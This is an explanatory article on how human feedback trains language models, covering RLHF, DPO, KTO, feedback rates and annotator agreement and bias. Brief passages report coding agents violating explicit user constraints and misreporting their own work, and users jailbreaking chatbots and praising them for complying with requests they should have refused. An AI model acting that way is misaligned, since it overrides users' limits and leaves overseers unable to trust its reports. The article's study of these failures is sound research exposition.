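# Quality and frequency of human feedback used to train and adapt language models

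## How human feedback reaches a language model

Human feedback on a language model is any judgement, reaction or correction a person gives in response to text the model has produced. A language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selecting one, and repeating. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of existing text, but continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) showed that training on people's judgements can make a model much better at following instructions. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on such judgements to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

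Feedback now comes from ordinary users as well as paid evaluators. Developers train models on it, and a user who corrects an answer mid-conversation also changes the next answer.

### One request, four channels

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a long report and types "summarise this report for my team". The summary can receive feedback through four channels.

*Annotator feedback* comes from people a developer pays to compare or rate responses under written guidelines. An annotator sees the request beside two summaries and marks one as better. Annotators usually have no connection with the person who made the request. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted, and told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that contractors could misread what a writer meant.

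*Button feedback* is a click on a rating control, in this case a thumbs down under the summary. The developer receives the conversation, the response and the rating, but no explanation of what was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a different control, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message.

*Conversational feedback* is praise, complaint or correction in the user's next message. For example, a user might reply to a summary with "too long, and you missed the budget". The user identifies two faults and implies how to fix each, but doesn't specify how short the summary should be or which budget figures matter.

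A *behavioural signal* is something the user does other than rating or commenting. Here the user pastes the summary into an email, cuts three paragraphs, adds a line on the budget and sends it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, argue that such edits should be of reasonable quality because the user needs the finished text, whereas an annotator judges for pay. Copying, retrying, interrupting and leaving are also behavioural signals, but they are harder to interpret than edits. For example, a user who leaves may have found what they wanted or given up.

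### Changing the weights, or only the next answer

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use the model. Feedback changes them only when a developer trains the model further. Once the developer releases the new version, everyone who uses it gets the change.

A model can also adapt to feedback within a conversation, without changing its weights. It computes each answer from its context, the text available to it. If a user complains that a summary of a report is too long and omits the budget, the context then includes the report, the request, the first summary and the complaint, so the second summary can be shorter and include the budget. The correction does not affect other users, and it carries over to a new conversation only if the product stores it.

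Feedback that a user gives in conversation can also be used to train the model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a model often revises its answer well once it has the user's follow-up in context. Their method gives the model the original request again with the follow-up attached, and measures how the probability of each token in the old answer changes. Training then penalises tokens that became less likely and reinforces those that became more likely. In their example, a user asks for a more direct answer, and the update penalises the filler words and reinforces the answer itself.

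When a correction moves from the context into the weights, its *scope* matters, meaning whether it applies only to this answer, to this user from now on, or to everyone. "You missed the budget" probably concerns only this summary. "Too long" might be about this summary or about everything this user will ask for, and if many users write it, perhaps about the model's habits in general. None of the four channels records which scope the user meant. Misra and colleagues treat scope as depending on whose edits the developer collects, since a model learns one person's preferences from that person's edits and needs edits from many people to learn general ones. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) covers preferences that apply to one user from now on. It describes an agent that infers the preference behind a user's edits and applies it to later responses. The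 agent ties each preference to a context, since someone who wants short summaries of reports may not want short emails.

### From comparisons to a reward

The classic procedure for training on annotator feedback is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues carried it out in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that outputs a number predicting how highly people would rate a given response to a prompt. Finally, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make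 high-scoring answers more likely.

Annotators do not supply the numbers. They supply choices, and the *Bradley–Terry model* connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If summary A has a reward of 1.5 and summary B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. A less probable choice gets a larger penalty, whether it is informative or mistaken.

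The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so a score means nothing by itself. It also has no term for the person judging, so a reward model of this kind cannot distinguish error from genuine disagreement. For example, a difference of 1 fits a pool of annotators who all prefer A but choose B by mistake 27% of the time, and it fits equally well a pool in which 27% sincerely prefer B.

A reward model lets the developer score any number of new responses without a person present, but any bias it learned from its labels affects every score. It is also reliable only for responses fairly similar to the ones it was trained on. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the score, and this penalty grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. A setting, β, controls the penalty's strength.

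### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is slow and often unstable, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same comparisons without either a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their argument runs in three steps. For any given reward and any β, the best possible language model has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. One can turn that relation around and write the reward in terms of the language model:

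r = β log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a formula for the annotator's choice that contains only the language model's own probabilities, and the developer can train on it directly. This method, *DPO*, makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

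Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. The method has since become standard enough that *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls the DPO objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. DPO reaches the same result as RLHF only under certain assumptions, as the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates.

DPO still needs pairs of responses, but a thumbs down rates only one. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. As in DPO, the reward of a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the new model than under the starting model. The reference point is an estimate of how far the new model has drifted overall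 from the starting model. Training pushes the rewards of desirable responses above that point and those of undesirable ones below it, with separate weights for the two groups in case one is much larger.

In experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. KTO also largely ignores examples whose reward is already extreme in either direction, which protects it from some mislabelled data but risks skipping examples that are correct but hard. Most of the data in these tests began as preference pairs, which the researchers split by marking the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They called this a naive assumption. The results show that training can work without pairs, but not that users' clicks are as good as annotators' comparisons.

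Developers can also train a reward model on clicks. Han and colleagues trained one to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart, counting every response without a heart as a zero. A zero in such data mostly means that nobody reacted, not that someone disliked the response. In an April 2025 model update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

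Edits are the most versatile form of feedback. According to Misra and colleagues, one edited summary gives a developer a corrected text to imitate, a pair in which the edited version beats the original, and a measure of how much the user had to change, counted in insertions, deletions and substitutions. A user who stops editing once the text is good enough leaves a version that is better than the original but perhaps still mediocre. A model that imitates this version will learn the mediocrity too, although the pair remains valid. Misra and colleagues used simulated users, so their experiments do not show how real users edit. Commercial models already learn from behavioural signals. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues from the coding-software company Cursor, describes releasing versions of a model to users, observing how they respond,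 and turning those responses into rewards.

### Five kinds of conversational feedback

Messages need sorting before anyone can train on them. The most useful scheme so far comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, who adapted an earlier classification of how people respond to chatbot errors. Applied to the summary, their five categories look like this:

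- Positive feedback: "Thanks, that's just what they need."
- Rephrasing, where the user asks again as if for the first time: "Give me a short overview of the report for my colleagues."
- Pointing out an error without a correction: "That's not right."
- Pointing out an error with a correction: "No, I wanted half a page, with the budget in it."
- Asking for clarification, where the user asks for something the response should have contained: "Does the report give a budget?"

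The last four count as negative, but developers can use them in different ways. A correction identifies what to fix, while "that's not right" on its own only marks the response as bad. A rephrased request can supply a preference pair if the second response was better than the first. A request for clarification is only mildly negative, since it suggests that the response was heading in the right direction. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained on negative examples, they kept only the two categories that point out an error, because these were the strongest signals. They used KTO because the examples did not come in pairs.

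The categories are not sharply separated. A second annotator rechecked part of the data and chose the same category as the first in 79% of the cases that both annotators had recognised as feedback. One message can also belong to two categories, as when a user praises an answer and asks for the rest of it. The scheme leaves out users who notice an error and carry on without mentioning it, because their messages contain no feedback.

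Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use the same five categories and separate a message's *polarity*, whether it is positive or negative, from its content. "That's not right" and "you missed the budget" are both negative, but the second also says what was wrong, and a method that keeps only polarity loses that information.

Researchers use the word "implicit" for different kinds of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call feedback in users' messages explicit, and reserve "implicit" for cases such as a user who moves on to the next question, satisfied or not. Liu and colleagues call the same five categories of message feedback implicit, and Kleine Buening and colleagues use the term for follow-up messages in general. Han and colleagues apply it to hearts, although a person who presses one is deliberately rating the response. Two findings about "implicit feedback"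 may therefore concern entirely different data, so it is safer to go by the channel the feedback came through than by the label.

### What makes feedback good

The quality of feedback covers three questions, one of which is whether the feedback is correct. An annotator comparing summaries of a report may prefer the one that reads better and miss that its budget figure is wrong, and a user who has not read the report may do the same. Collecting many labels averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones. An unusual preference is not a mistake if the person reports it accurately.

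Forms of feedback also differ in how much information they carry. A click or a single comparison carries at most one bit. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons but at most about 18 bits, because many of the comparisons follow from the others. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from such rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. A written complaint can carry far more information, but the developer has to interpret it first.

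Finally, feedback may not represent the people the model serves. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not with human values in general. Han and colleagues give that gap as their reason for collecting feedback from users. But users choose whether to click or complain, and the tastes of those who do may differ from the tastes of those who stay silent. For example, a manager who cuts every summary to half a page gives correct and detailed feedback, but a model trained mainly on that manager's edits would write summaries too short for most other teams.

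## How often people give feedback, and who gives it

Users choose whether to react to an answer, and most of the time they don't. How often they do is hard to say, because published *feedback rates* (the share of some stated unit that carries feedback) run from 0.1% to more than half. These figures are mostly compatible, because they describe different channels and have different denominators: hearts per message, conversations with a complaint anywhere in them, or messages from people who kept talking after the first answer. A rate therefore means little without its unit. Annotator feedback has no such rate, because the developer decides how many responses the annotators judge.

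The main figures on chat feedback come from Meta's chatbot and two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS) holds a million conversations from a site where people try out and compare models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their chat logs, so it is closer to everyday use.

| Measured by | What counts as feedback | Unit | Rate |
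|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart | Model message | About 0.1% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | Praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error, asking for clarification | LMSYS conversation with at least two exchanges | 77 of 223 (35%), which they report as about 30% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, automatically | Same categories | Same | 115,312 of 334,319 (34%) |
| Liu and colleagues, WildChat | Same categories | User's second message | 30 of 34 (88%) |
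| | | User's fifth message or later | 85 of 86 (99%) |
| Liu and colleagues, LMSYS | Same categories | User's second message | 43 of 74 (58%) |
| | | User's fifth message or later | 24 of 25 (96%) |

The feedback rate can change threefold depending on which conversations are counted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded conversations with a single exchange, about two thirds of the million, because a user who sends one message has no chance to comment on the reply. The same 115,312 conversations with feedback make up 12% of the full million.

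The definition of feedback matters about as much. Of the 101 cases found by hand, 37 were rephrased requests, 24 were requests for clarification, 31 pointed out an error, and 9 were positive. If feedback means only telling the model that it was right or wrong, the count falls to 40.

Liu and colleagues used the same categories but found much higher rates because they counted messages from people who had continued the conversation. Users who get what they want from the first answer can leave, so those who stay are more likely to have something left to fix. This partly explains the 99% rate at the fifth message and beyond.

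Their sample was also small, at 109 conversations. Only 34 came from WildChat, so the 88% at the second message is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 73% and 95%. The 58% for LMSYS is inflated because they took those conversations from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. If the conversations outside that set had no feedback in the second message, the rate across all 223 conversations would be nearer 20%.

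Larger samples need an automatic detector, and the detectors are inaccurate. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. It found 36% of the feedback their annotators had marked, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. If 60% of messages contained feedback, a detector like this would flag only about 35%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a different model and prompt, and their detector overcounted. It flagged 134 passages where the hand annotation had 101, and only 58 of those it flagged were correct. Their manual and automatic rates match closely, but these errors make the match weaker evidence that the automatic rate is reliable.

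A substantial minority of longer chats probably contain some conversational feedback, mostly requests to redo or extend an answer, but many faults pass without comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which earlier annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. They think users now comment more because they expect more from models and talk to them more naturally. That may be right, but they had only one older dataset for comparison, and its users may have differed in other ways.

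### What people react to

Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched conversations automatically and found about 15 messages with negative feedback for every one with positive feedback. They find this unsurprising, because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

Users sometimes praise answers that the model should not have given. From each collection, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts whose answers drew praise, 1,000 whose answers drew complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them all for toxicity with an automatic tool. The prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were *jailbreaking*, or trying to talk a model out of its safety training, and used praise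 to encourage it further.

Liu and colleagues also scored how specific and demanding the prompts were. Prompts that led to praise scored highest in WildChat, perhaps because users were pleased when the model handled a hard and clearly stated request, but lowest in LMSYS. A "great, thank you" could therefore come from a satisfied professional or from someone extracting harmful instructions, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone.

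Liu and colleagues found little sign that refusals explained many of the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among random ones. Users mostly complained about poor answers. This comparison covers only the kinds of complaints that the weak detector described above could find.

Han and colleagues report that hearts are concentrated in companionship-like conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often press one to end a chat warmly. Correct answers about spreadsheet formulas presumably get fewer hearts, even when they are useful.

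### How the interface affects who responds

Whether people give feedback depends partly on the controls they have. To leave a heart, users of Meta's chatbot have to hold a finger down on the message and then pick the heart, so they need to know the option exists. ChatGPT has displayed thumbs next to its answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, asked 526 ChatGPT users about their feedback in May 2023. Of these, 76% had clicked a thumb at least once, 63% had requested a new answer and then rated it as better, worse or the same, and 29% had written a comment in the box that opened after a click.

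The 76% isn't comparable with Meta's 0.1%, because someone who has clicked once in a thousand messages counts towards the 76% but has a click rate of 0.1%. The sample also leaned heavily towards people who give feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts, and they used questions about chatbot use and feedback to screen the participants they recruited through a paid survey platform. They say that the respondents don't statistically represent ChatGPT's users. The answers are also self-reported, and the 53% of clickers who said they clicked a thumb at least half the times they used ChatGPT may have overstated how often they did so.

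The survey is more useful for comparing respondents with each other. Daily users were more likely than occasional ones to click thumbs up or down, and people who had worked with AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak. The kinds of feedback people gave were similar across demographic groups, except that written comments varied by region. Among the 78 respondents who had never used any of the three feedback options, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing about them, which is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

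The interface may also affect what people comment on. In 2023, ChatGPT's comment box had checkboxes about whether the answer was helpful, true and harmless. Users couldn't revise a comment after sending it or see anyone else's. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked people why they had written their most recent comment, the most common reasons were to contribute to AI development, to say something about their own use of the tool, and to report a bug. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons. The researchers attribute this to a design that encourages quick, individual remarks about performance. But they had no other interface to compare it with, so users may instead mostly care about performance.

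### How often people correct coding agents

Coding agents are language models that read and edit files and run commands on their own, returning to the user between stretches of work. They leave detailed logs, so researchers can see much more of how people respond to them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7% after it had finished, which together make up about half of all turns.

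Much of this pushback seems to be ordinary steering rather than a sign that the agent failed. Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work, but also changes of plan, such as when a user thinks of a better idea after seeing the first attempt. A language model that rated whole sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. The rate of pushback also varies with the work, and it reached 74% for changes to the visible parts of websites and apps.

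The figure is also rough. A small language model labelled the messages, and its labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels on 79% of 100 test prompts. If all its mistakes were in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. The 589 users in the dataset were early adopters who had chosen to install a logging tool.

A stricter definition gives far fewer cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts breakdowns only when the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer visibly objected. A second check removed nearly half of the candidates because the log didn't support them. That left 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, or about 0.8 per session. Sessions in SWE-chat average about 13 user messages, so a pushback rate of 46% implies about six pushbacks per session. The gap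 is partly due to the many short sessions in Tang and colleagues' data. Most of the rest comes from the definition, since one breakdown can take several messages to sort out and a change of plan doesn't count. The two studies share some data, so they aren't independent.

The most common trigger, found in 38% of the breakdowns, was the agent violating an explicit constraint, such as a request for a minimal change. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. A breakdown could have more than one of these faults. Tang and colleagues could count only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so they missed cases where developers quietly discarded the output or fixed it themselves.

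Developers often reject an agent's code without saying so. Baumann and colleagues traced each line of code and found that only 59% of what the agents wrote survived into the versions developers saved. Most of the rest was code the developer chose not to keep. This behavioural signal exists for nearly every line, so it is far denser than clicks, but it is ambiguous. A larger share of the agent's code survived when the agent wrote practically everything (65%) than when the developer also wrote some (56%), and the researchers point out that this could reflect better code or less careful checking.

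Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newer users, but also more often let it act without asking. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions at first and in more than 40% by their 750th. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

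A developer who treated every interruption of an agent as a complaint would penalise some good work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, which is closer to success than to failure.

Approvals are even harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of the commands Claude Code asks permission to run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most commands are probably harmless, but Anthropic also suspects that many people approve them without reading. The company was arguing for a product change that would remove most of these prompts, so it had a reason to stress that explanation. Either way, when users approve nearly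 everything, an approval gives little information about any particular action. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the prompts switched off, and in August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default on several plans, so there are fewer approvals to record.

### What clicks can reveal about silent users

When few users give feedback, the feedback can be badly misleading even if all of it is sincere. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses, of which 8,000 satisfy the user and 2,000 don't. If satisfied users click thumbs up 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users click thumbs down 4% of the time, the developer receives 40 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Only 33% of the clicks are positive, even though 80% of the responses satisfied the user.

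Collecting more clicks doesn't help. With 100,000 responses the developer would receive 400 thumbs up and 800 thumbs down, which is still 33%. The source of the error is easier to see in terms of ratios:

thumbs up / thumbs down = (satisfied / dissatisfied) × (click rate when satisfied / click rate when dissatisfied)

In the example this is 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. The developer can observe the 1/2 but can't work out the 4 without knowing the 1/8, which the clicks don't show. If the developer assumes that both groups click equally often, the estimated share of satisfied users is 33%. If the developer assumes that dissatisfied users are 20 times as likely to click, the estimate is 91%.

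Nobody clicked on 9,880 of the responses. Without an assumption about what those users thought, the share of satisfactory responses could be anywhere from 0.4%, if only the 40 with a thumbs up were satisfactory, to 99.2%, if all the unrated ones were too. For the same reason, the 15 negative messages for every positive one in LMSYS don't mean that users disliked 94% of the answers.

Reweighting can correct for some of this bias. It works when the developer can see how people who rate responses differ from those who don't, and when, among people alike in those ways, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. Suppose daily users receive 2,000 of the 10,000 responses, are satisfied with 60% and rate 5%, whether or not they are satisfied. Occasional users receive the other 8,000, are satisfied with 85% and rate 0.5%, again regardless of satisfaction. Daily users then give 60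 thumbs up in 100 ratings and occasional users give 34 in 40, so 67% of all ratings are positive. Weighting each group by its share of responses instead of its share of ratings gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 85% = 80%, the true satisfaction rate.

Reweighting fails in the original example because the decision to click depends on satisfaction. Sorting users by country, language or frequency of use would leave the same distortion inside every group. The remedy is to ask people who wouldn't otherwise have responded. A survey of 400 randomly chosen responses would estimate satisfaction to within about four percentage points if nearly everyone answered. If most people ignored it, the same distortion would return.

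Comparing two models is easier than measuring how satisfied people are with one. If the developer assigns users to the models at random and shows them the same buttons, satisfied users in both groups should click thumbs up at the same rate. The number of thumbs up per response is the share of satisfied users multiplied by that rate, so the rate cancels out when the developer compares the models. A model that satisfies 85% of users would get about 6% more thumbs up than one that satisfies 80%. Han and colleagues compared versions of Meta's model this way, by randomly assigning users and counting hearts.

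The comparison is unreliable if one of the models changes how readily people click. Since users often press a heart as a goodbye, a model that writes warmer farewells could collect more hearts without being more useful. Checking both thumbs up and thumbs down helps a little, because higher satisfaction should increase thumbs up and reduce thumbs down, whereas a greater readiness to click should increase both. For the same reason, it isn't safe to compare click rates between products with different buttons, or from before and after a redesign.

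Rare clicks also make comparisons between models noisy. Each version in Meta's test handled at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million responses produce about 1,000 hearts, and the counts for two identical models could easily differ by up to 9% by chance. A developer would need several million responses per model to detect the 6% difference above reliably.

Training on clicks takes far more responses. To collect 100,000 positive clicks at a rate of 0.1%, a developer needs 100 million responses. A product that gives 100,000 responses a day would take nearly three years, and by then the developer would have long since replaced the model that received the early clicks. Meta can work at this scale. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. But even 100,000 hearts may leave few for a given subject. Hearts aren't spread evenly,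 but if they were, a subject that makes up 1% of traffic would get about 1,000.

Conversations are a richer source of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations, but only about 11,000 were positive. In their own check, fewer than half of the passages their detector flagged had been flagged correctly. Developers who pay annotators don't have to wait for users to give feedback, and can choose what gets judged.

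## Agreement, error and disagreement among paid annotators

Unlike most users, paid annotators give feedback, but two of them who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently, and the developer has to work out why.

*Random error* has no consistent direction. A tired annotator may mean to choose the left-hand summary but click the right-hand one, and over many labels such slips fall on both sides about equally. *Systematic error* pushes labels in the same direction. If every annotator prefers the more confident of two answers although it is false, the labels are unanimous and wrong, and collecting more of them only makes the developer surer of the wrong answer. *Genuine disagreement* occurs when annotators have different preferences and report them correctly, as when one wants half a page and another wants two.

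A single label looks the same in all these cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs more labels or someone who can check the content:

| | The same person labels the pair again | Several people label the pair | An expert checks the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired annotator clicks the wrong side | Usually switches sides | Most choose the other side | Backs the majority |
| Everyone prefers a confident falsehood | Chooses the same side | Nearly all agree | Contradicts nearly everyone |
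| Two annotators want different lengths | Each chooses the same side as before | They split | Finds no mistake on either side |

Repeat labels from the same annotator can't on their own separate a shared mistake from a matter of taste, because both persist when the annotator labels the item again. Slips and differences in taste both make annotators disagree, so labels from several people can't tell them apart. Expert checks help only if the expert looks for mistakes, since an expert who picks a favourite adds one more person's taste.

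### What agreement implies about accuracy

Developers usually report how often two annotators choose the same side. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite the early figures that people still quote, about 73% for general instructions and 76% for summarisation. Under some strong assumptions, one can work out from such a figure how often annotators are right. Suppose each pair has a better answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

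agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting the probability that two annotators agree to 0.73 gives each annotator a probability p = (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84, of being right. A majority of three annotators is right when at least two of them are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93. On this reading, 73% agreement is high enough for three cheap labels to give a fairly reliable answer.

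The trouble is that very different situations also produce 73% agreement:

| What produces the 73% | One annotator is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes on 16% of labels | 84% | 93% |
| The same, but on one pair in five a confident falsehood attracts 84% of annotators | 70% | 76% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are guesses | 73% | 73% |
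| 84% of annotators like long answers and 16% like short ones | No right answer | No right answer |

If annotators share the bias, adding more of them cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because on the remaining fifth of pairs each extra label strengthens the wrong majority. If they guess, extra labels don't help. If their tastes differ, a vote of three picks the long answer 93% of the time, which reliably records the majority's taste but leaves out everyone else's.

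Newer agreement rates are not clearly higher, and the tasks differ too much to show a trend. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement on 300 pairs of answers.

The study of research reports sets too low a limit when it treats 71.4% as the practical maximum for any model trained on its labels. If the experts' mistakes are independent, 71.4% agreement implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time. A model that always picked the better report would match a single expert's label whenever that expert was right, which is also about 83% of the time. The limit would be 71.4% only if every pair were either obvious to all the experts or so close that they chose at random.

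### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who click at random between two answers still agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) subtracts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If both annotators choose left and right equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, and 73% agreement gives κ = 0.23 / 0.5 = 0.46. If the developer tends to put the stronger model's answer on the left, so that both annotators choose left 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 73% agreement gives κ = 0.05 / 0.32 ≈ 0.16.

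Kappa makes it possible to compare tasks with different numbers of labels. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of the items and two of the three on 53%, so on average a pair agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 71% for research reports. If the four labels were used equally often, chance agreement would be 25% and κ about 0.42, almost the same as the 0.41 for the reports. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), annotators comparing user interfaces reached 0.53 on a version of kappa for more than two people. They all had degrees and long records of approved work, and earned $16 an hour. On the same version, the experts on research reports ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation, as one would expect if taste matters more in the arts.

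Kappa becomes misleading when nearly all labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, so κ was 0. The opposite failure is more dangerous. If annotators all believe the same confident falsehoods, κ is high even though their labels are wrong.

Filtering can also raise kappa without any annotator changing their mind. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from data collected for the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, measured with a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers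 kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those were more than two points apart. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it further, to 0.878. If five annotators give −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, these rules keep 2, 2 and 3 and discard the labels of the two who preferred the first answer.

The most impressive recent figure is a weighted kappa of 0.890, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* for more than 40,000 pairs judged by over 6,400 annotators. They credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but they measured agreement after filtering the data much as was done for the earlier dataset. That dataset shows that filtering alone can raise moderate agreement to this level. Dropping unclear pairs may well be sensible for training, but the resulting kappa measures agreement among the labels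 that were kept, not how often annotators agreed before filtering.

### Confident answers and missed errors

The best evidence of a shared bias comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers had language models write 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the writing was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made.

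Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers found more. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). The influence could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assured, but that would not as easily explain why the gap in errors found was wider for assertive answers.

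Inattention doesn't seem to be the explanation. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers written for a different request, and annotators rated them lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Apparently, once people decide an answer is bad, they see other faults in it. In their overall ratings, annotators also gave much less weight to factual errors than to refusals, which are far easier to spot.

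The researchers who did the checking knew the hypothesis, and the models date from 2023. No one seems to have repeated the study directly with models from 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap, because newer models write more fluently and their errors may be harder to find. Other papers report similar results. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people re-examined pairs from an existing dataset that an automatic method had flagged as probably biased. They found cases where annotators had chosen long or flattering answers over more accurate ones. Because they checked only flagged pairs, their results don't measure how common such mistakes are. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects results from several datasets in which annotators favoured longer answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs.

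### Differing tastes

Length is also the most common subject of genuine disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per pair of responses, including the labels that developers usually discard. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless everyone's preference was slight. By this measure, 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 diverged.

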